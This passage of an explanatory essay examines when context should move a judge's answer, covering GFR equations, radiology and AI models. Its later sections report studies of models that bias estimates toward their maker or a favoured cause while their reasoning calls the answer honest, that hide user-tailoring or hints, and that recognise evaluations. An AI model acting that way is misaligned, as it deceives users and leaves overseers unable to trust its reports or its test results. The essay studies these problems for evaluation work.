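estimated GFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For women, κ is 0.7 and α is −0.241, and for men they are 0.9 and −0.302. At age 50 with a creatinine of 1.2, the estimate is 55 for a woman and 74 for a man. A lasting GFR below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, so the diagnosis can still depend on the patient's sex.

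The argument for keeping race in GFR equations is that it makes them more accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes a study by Hsu and colleagues in which leaving race out of creatinine equations increased their errors, even after the researchers accounted for several other influences on creatinine. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others. Underestimates can lead to unnecessary diagnoses or drug doses that are too small, and overestimates can delay treatment.

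Critics of the old equation point to a different harm. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites work by Vyas and colleagues, who found that the equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients and contributed to delays in joining the transplant waiting list. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue more generally that using race as a stand-in for biology has led to inappropriate and unjust treatment. Race is a social category, and people with the same label can differ widely in ancestry, diet and build. A group average may fit an individual badly, although this is also true of averages by sex, which the new equation still uses.

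Both sides can be right about the errors, since the old equation could overestimate kidney function in Black patients and the new one could underestimate it. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six criteria used by the US task force that recommended the change. These included accuracy, the consequences for care and how well each approach centred on patients. The task force judged the new equation accurate enough, even though it wasn't the most accurate for every group.

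*Cystatin C* offers a way out of much of this dispute. It is a protein in the blood that also indicates kidney function, and Hsu and colleagues found that race didn't affect the accuracy of estimates based on it. If G is the true GFR, C the cystatin C level and R the patient's race, the ideal case is

P(G | C, R) = P(G | C).

Once the doctor knows C, learning R doesn't change the probability of any value of G. Race then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have no effect, even though it was informative before the test. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that estimates based on both creatinine and cystatin C agree better with measured GFR than estimates based on creatinine alone, and leave a smaller gap between racial groups.

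A proxy should be used only when the measurement it stands for is unavailable. But *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that cystatin C tests cost more and are less widely available. Where a hospital doesn't offer the test, someone still has to choose between the two equations.

### Where probability runs out

Probability theory can rule out a detail that adds nothing to what the judge already knows and limit how far an informative detail should move the answer, but it can't determine what the judge should be predicting. In the emergency study that Young and Matthews cite, being a woman predicted a lower chance of receiving an opioid. A model could predict those prescriptions perfectly and still give women bad advice, because the records don't show what patients needed. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital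 admissions* raises a similar concern about models trained on past admissions, and suggests that race may be more suitable for checking such models for unfairness than for making the predictions.

Probability theory also can't decide who should bear the errors. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes between using race to help a patient choose a treatment and using it to rank patients on a list where everyone wants to be first. A patient deciding whether to take a cholesterol-lowering statin gains from a more accurate estimate of their own risk. Good's theorem covers this case, because the person who uses the information also benefits from it. It doesn't cover a patient who waits longer for a kidney because of an average for their race, even if the extra information improves results for patients overall. A GFR estimate can affect both kinds of decision, which is partly why it was so hard to agree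 on the equation.

Forensic scientists' formal definition of task relevance has the same limit, since it depends only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. So probability alone can't settle whether a judge should use a detail about a patient's group. Many of the shifts in these experiments don't raise that difficulty. Typing in lower case, for example, couldn't plausibly be strong enough evidence to justify sending a patient home. The ethical question can't be avoided when a group label improves the prediction and nobody can get, or will pay for, the measurement that would replace it.

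## How to test whether a shift is legitimate

In most of the seven cases, the verdict depends on comparing what the context could properly change with what it did change.

| Judge and context | What the context could properly change | What it did change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading chest X-rays with a suggestive history | Where they look, and the diagnosis | Abnormalities found, diagnoses, and signs reported on unclear films | Good for search, right direction for diagnosis, doubtful for signs |
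| Radiologists reading mammograms with a history or an expected rate of disease | Where they look, and the threshold | Often the threshold, sometimes accuracy | Legitimate in principle, but the doctor may count the history twice |
| Fingerprint examiners who know about a confession or an alibi | Nothing about the prints | Some examiners withdrew earlier matches | Spurious, though the experiments are small |
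| AI models reading chest X-rays with notes | The diagnosis, and the best guess about the film | Most answers, towards the text | Often a sensible choice of source, but not an independent reading |
| AI models that know what the user believes | The probability, usually by a little | Many answers, even on questions the model could answer | Often the right direction, usually too large |
| AI models given reworded prompts or irrelevant details | Almost nothing, unless the meaning changes | Some individual answers, more than average accuracy | Spurious when the effect exceeds the noise floor |
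| AI models that know a patient's sex, race, income or writing style | The probability of some diseases, and what the patient can afford | Diagnoses, urgency and tests, depending on the model | Varies with the detail and the question |

Several verdicts are mixed because one piece of context can have several effects, and each effect needs its own verdict.

### Seven questions, in order

1. What question did the judge have to answer?
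2. Does the context bear on that question?
3. Does the answer move in the right direction?
4. Does it move by the right amount, given how reliable the source is?
5. Has someone already counted the context, or will the recipient count it again?
6. May the judge use the context at all?
7. Does the judge disclose the influence?

Testing in this order saves work because if the context has no bearing on the question, any shift beyond random variation is spurious, and there is no need to calculate how large the shift should be. Fairness comes late because it is a difficult question only when the context would improve the answer. Disclosure comes last because it can't make a spurious shift legitimate, though it helps the recipient avoid counting the context twice.

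*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that raises most of these questions. The researchers asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned considering an investment in an AI company. They varied the company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when it was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor.

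The user asked about the industry as a whole, and the company they favour is almost no evidence about that, so its name should not move the answer. But someone who mentions an investment may want to know whether that company would survive a crash, and then the name matters a great deal. Models sometimes interpreted the question that way. Betley and colleagues also tried a version that left less room for that interpretation. The user quoted a tweet criticising language models, with an AI company tagged at the end, and asked how likely it was that *any* company would use such models to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave higher probabilities when the tagged company was Anthropic.

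In the investment version, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning without stating whether the conflict had affected its estimate. Users can't correct for the conflict unless they know how much it changed the estimate, for example that it made the estimate five points too low. An investor who already thinks well of Anthropic may take the low probability as independent support for that opinion.

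### An experiment with six conditions

Experiments cannot decide what the judge should be answering or whether it is fair to use a detail, but they can help with the other questions. The design below starts from a baseline in which the judge sees the item without the context and adds six conditions.

| Condition | Compare it with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | The baseline | How often answers change by chance |
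| Rewording | The identical repeat | Whether wording matters when the meaning is the same |
| Irrelevant context | The rewording | Whether the judge reacts to content that has no bearing on the question |
| True context | The baseline, and a statistical combination of the baseline answer and the context | Whether the answer moves in the right direction, and far enough |
| Misleading context | The true context | How far the judge follows the context when it is wrong |
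| Context alone | The true context | How much the item adds to the answer |

The irrelevant notes should look like the real ones and be about as long, or the judge may react to the format. The true histories should come from ordinary records, including unhelpful ones. A misleading history can come from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In every condition, the experimenter should ask the judge separately what is visible and how likely the disease is.

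Few experiments include all six conditions. Lee and colleagues' chest X-ray benchmark has matched true and misleading texts, but they ran each prompt only once. Their settings kept randomness low, but without repeats they can't tell how many of the switches would have happened anyway.

The context-alone condition is easy to leave out, but it can change what a good score means. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model given only the text of the questions got 55% right, beating two of the five vision–language models that also received the X-rays. The text-only model scored 92% on one part of the test, where the finding in the question was always present and answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

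This design takes more time and more people with human readers. Each reader can judge a given film in only one or two of the conditions, with weeks between readings, and the experimenter has to vary which readers see which version. The identical repeat is still worth including, since radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings.

### Comparing answers item by item

Average accuracy can miss most of a context's effect on a model's answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of test questions. They ran each question 20 times without this text and twice with each of ten such passages. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2 points, from 81% to 79%, but its chance of answering a given question correctly moved by an average of 4.6 points beyond what random variation between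 runs would produce, up for some questions and down for others. For the tenth of questions with the largest drops, the chance fell by 26 points.

The gibberish sometimes improved accuracy too, by 8.5 points for one small Gemini model on graduate-level science questions. That shift is as spurious as a drop would be, because made-up words contain no evidence about science, and nobody could rely on the improvement. The questions that changed most were different for each model, so users can't predict from one model's results which questions will change most for another.

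When measures like these count both rises and falls as positive changes, random variation alone produces a score above zero. Picking out the worst tenth of questions also selects some that did badly by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of both effects by drawing two groups of answers from the runs without gibberish and comparing them as if one group had received it. They also use some of the runs to find the worst questions and different runs to measure the damage.

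The precision of a paired experiment depends on two kinds of variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question. He uses this to compare two models, but it works equally well for one model in two contexts. If N is the number of items and K is the number of times the experimenter runs each item in each context, the standard error of the average change is

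√((V₁ + V₂/K) / N).

Here V₁ is how much the real effect of the context varies between items, and V₂ is the random variation in the difference between single answers. Repeating the prompts reduces only V₂'s contribution to the standard error. Suppose V₁ is 0.01, V₂ is 0.15 and there are 500 items. One run per context gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and ten runs give 0.7. After that, more runs help little, and the experimenter needs more items to reduce the error much further.

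Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, for the result to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. A difference of 2 to 4 points is enough when the analysis compares the models problem by problem and averages over repeated answers.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds several safeguards. He wanted to know whether further training had changed a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to accept being shut down, but the safeguards suit experiments on context too:

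- Compare two sets of answers from the unchanged model, and check that the difference is close to zero.
- Create effects of known strength, and check that the experiment detects them. Kaplan trained models on medical advice with a growing share of harmful answers. An experiment on context could use sources with different stated accuracies.
- When there is no detectable effect, state how large an effect the experiment could have missed.
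- Treat the paraphrases of one question as a group. Six wordings of 30 questions provide much less evidence than 180 separate questions, because answers to the same question tend to move together.

Kaplan also found that when one model reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice in its training was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An experiment on context should therefore use the same reasoning setting as the people who will rely on the model, or test with reasoning both on and off.

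### A worked example

Suppose a model has to say whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays shows a patient with pneumonia, and half of them do. The results, all invented, are:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Film alone | 70% correct |
| Identical repeat | 3% of answers change |
| Rewording | 4% of answers change |
| Irrelevant note | 9% of answers change, still 70% correct |
| True history | 78% correct |
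| Misleading history | 45% correct |
| History alone | 77% correct |
| Statistical combination of film-alone answers and true history | 82% correct |

Without rewording, 30 answers (3%) change, which is the noise floor. Rewording changes 40, an excess of one percentage point. If the two sets of changes are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for this excess runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points. The experiment therefore detected no effect of wording, and an excess above about 2.6 points is unlikely.

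The model's sensitivity to irrelevant notes is a real fault. The notes change 90 answers, five percentage points more than rewording does, with an interval of about 3 to 7 points. Accuracy stays at 70% because 45 answers go from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, but the corrections don't help the patients whose answers became wrong. Reporting only accuracy would hide this problem.

Suppose that, when given the true history, the model corrects 150 answers and changes 70 from right to wrong. The net gain is 80 answers, or 8 percentage points, with an interval of about 5 to 11, so the answers improve overall. The 70 changes for the worse aren't necessarily faults, because even an accurate history sometimes points to the wrong disease.

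The size of the shift is harder to defend. A statistical model that combines the film-alone answers with the history gets 82% right, so the information for those extra four points was available and the AI model failed to use it. The experimenter has to fit the statistical model on other patients, or the 82% will be too high. If the figure holds up, the hospital would do better to withhold the history from the AI model and combine it with the model's answers afterwards, unless the history helps the AI model search the film. To find out whether it does, the experimenter can also combine the history with the answers the AI model gave after reading it, as in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, and see whether the result beats 82%.

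The model uses both the history and the film but combines them badly. It is right 77% of the time with the history alone and 78% with both, a gain too small to show that it uses the film. When it is given a misleading history, from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, it is right 45% of the time. It would be right only 23% of the time if it followed the history and ignored the film.

The fall to 45% can't show that the model trusts histories too much. On the bell-curve model used earlier, even a reader who combined film and history perfectly would score 82% with true histories and only about 38% with these misleading ones.

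Whether the model should trust histories less depends on how many real histories are misleading. If that share is m, the model's accuracy with histories is

78% − 33% × m.

With the histories, the model is more accurate than the 70% it gets from the film alone as long as m, the share of histories that are misleading, is below about 24%. In a hospital where 2% are misleading, it would be right about 77% of the time, so it should use them. If 40% were misleading, it would be right about 65% of the time and should ignore them. Estimating m requires checking a sample of real records, because the experimenter chose how many histories to falsify in the experiment.

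### Why steadiness is not enough

If we skipped most of these tests and rewarded the model whose answers change least, we could favor a less accurate model. A model that always answers "no pneumonia" would score best because it would never change an answer after an irrelevant note or a misleading history, but it would be right only half of the time in the example. A model that read the film but ignored every history would also change its answers less than the one in the example, and would be eight points less accurate with true histories.

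Lotfinia and colleagues found a real model of the first kind. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision–language model, gave only "yes" answers, whichever X-ray it received, so it would score perfectly on a test of steadiness alone.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found a less extreme example by rewording questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B contradicted itself on 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, and the smaller MedGemma-4B on 18.2%. But MedGemma-27B also gave the same answer to 85% of the questions when a blank image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66% for the smaller model. Some of the larger model's consistency probably came from relying on the question instead of the X-ray.

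That comparison has limits. Across all the benchmark's questions about the same collection of X-rays, MedGemma-27B changed its answer more often than the smaller model. Also, if "no" is the usual answer to real films, a model that says "no" to a blank image will often give the same answer to both, even if it uses every film properly.

Lotfinia and colleagues have a better measure. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who either matched the first patient on the finding in question or didn't, and calculated

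share of correct answers that change when the finding differs − share that change when it is the same.

For Gemma-4-26B, the two shares were 54% and 22%, a difference of about 31 points. For Mistral-Small-4 they were 15% and 14%, so its answers changed about as often for no reason as for a good one. LLaVA-Med-7B scored exactly zero. A similar measure for context would take the share of answers that change when the history points to a different diagnosis and subtract the share that change when one irrelevant note replaces another. A model that never changes its answers, or changes them at random, would score poorly. But a model that copied the history would score well, so the experimenter still needs the accuracy results and the results for the history alone.

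The problem also occurs outside X-rays. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, models that got better at resisting users also got worse at accepting corrections from credible sources.

### Explanations that leave out the context

It would be much cheaper to ask the model what influenced it. Unfortunately, models' explanations are unreliable on exactly this point.

Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it wasn't. In other trials, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below the threshold. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no bet was mentioned, so about half of its estimates should have landed on each side.

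The bet has no bearing on giraffes. The threshold might be a hint about the answer, but it was the same in both versions, so it can't explain why the estimates followed the good cause. If a share b of the answers were biased and always landed on the good side, and the rest landed there half of the time, the total share on the good side would be

p = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2p − 1.

For Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, b was about 80%, so about 90% of their estimates benefited the good cause. For GPT-5.6, b was 16%. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these figures, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and some models may care less about the donation.

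In one trial, the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million. A summary of its reasoning described 48 million as its honest answer "regardless of how the question is framed". Qwen models more often wrote that they were aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause. Both kinds of estimate are biased, but a reader would learn this only from reasoning like Qwen's.

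Where the context comes from also affects how often a model discloses that it tailored its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's own leanings. These signs appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. When an answer matched the user's leanings, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. All 15 models stated this less often when the signs came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw material.

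Some of those answers may have matched by chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose. Overall, the answers took the user's side in only 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues tried to reduce chance matches by including only cases where the model didn't take a firm position without the signs, but some could remain. Their figures are therefore better evidence that disclosure varies with the source than they are of how often models conceal an influence.

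Telling models to name each source and explain how it shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring between tool output and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common for user messages.

A model's answer may not mention the context that influenced it, even when its reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. In 55% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer didn't, and in 12% neither did, so someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases. These figures probably overstate how often models admit the influence, because the paper counts any reference to the hint, even one that denies the hint matters.

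An experimenter can still use explanations to decide what to test. If the reasoning behind a diagnosis mentions the patient's job, changing the job is a worthwhile test. But an explanation that doesn't mention the job isn't evidence that the job had no effect.

### When the model notices the test

A model may also recognise that it is in an experiment. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three leading companies' model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined.

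Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models think about being tested unprompted and act on it, which is different from recognising a test when asked. The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. Betley and colleagues found that a note telling models they were being evaluated reduced the bias in their estimates on average. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiment, the questions that looked most like tests showed as much change as the others, though he can't rule out an effect.

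Signs that a model is being tested are also context, and the same questions apply to them. They don't affect what an X-ray shows, so they shouldn't change how the model describes a shadow on it. But they can legitimately change its estimate of the probability of disease. A model that recognised an experiment on context would be right to expect more disease than in a clinic and to trust the patient histories less. This would make its answers more accurate in the test, but a poor guide to how it behaves in clinical use.

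A paired comparison removes this problem only if the signs of a test are equally strong in both conditions. They often won't be, because a history that contradicts the film is itself a sign that someone planted it. In the worked example, a model might have scored 45% with misleading histories partly because it detected that some of them were planted. It could do worse in a hospital, where there would be fewer signs of a test.

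Experimenters can make a test more like the real application by using the same system prompt, record format and reasoning setting. The system prompt alone can matter a great deal. When Betley and colleagues added the system prompt from Claude's own chat service, the bias in Claude's estimates often fell sharply, although its reasoning still didn't mention the bias that remained. Experimenters can also run the same comparison in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one to see whether the effect of the context differs.

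The most realistic approach is to hide the misleading histories among ordinary cases, as Evans and colleagues did when they added test mammograms to a hospital's screening work. If the model's answers go only to the researchers, nobody's care depends on them. The drawback is that this approach needs many cases: if only 2% of the histories are misleading, the experimenter needs 25,000 cases to include 500 misleading ones.
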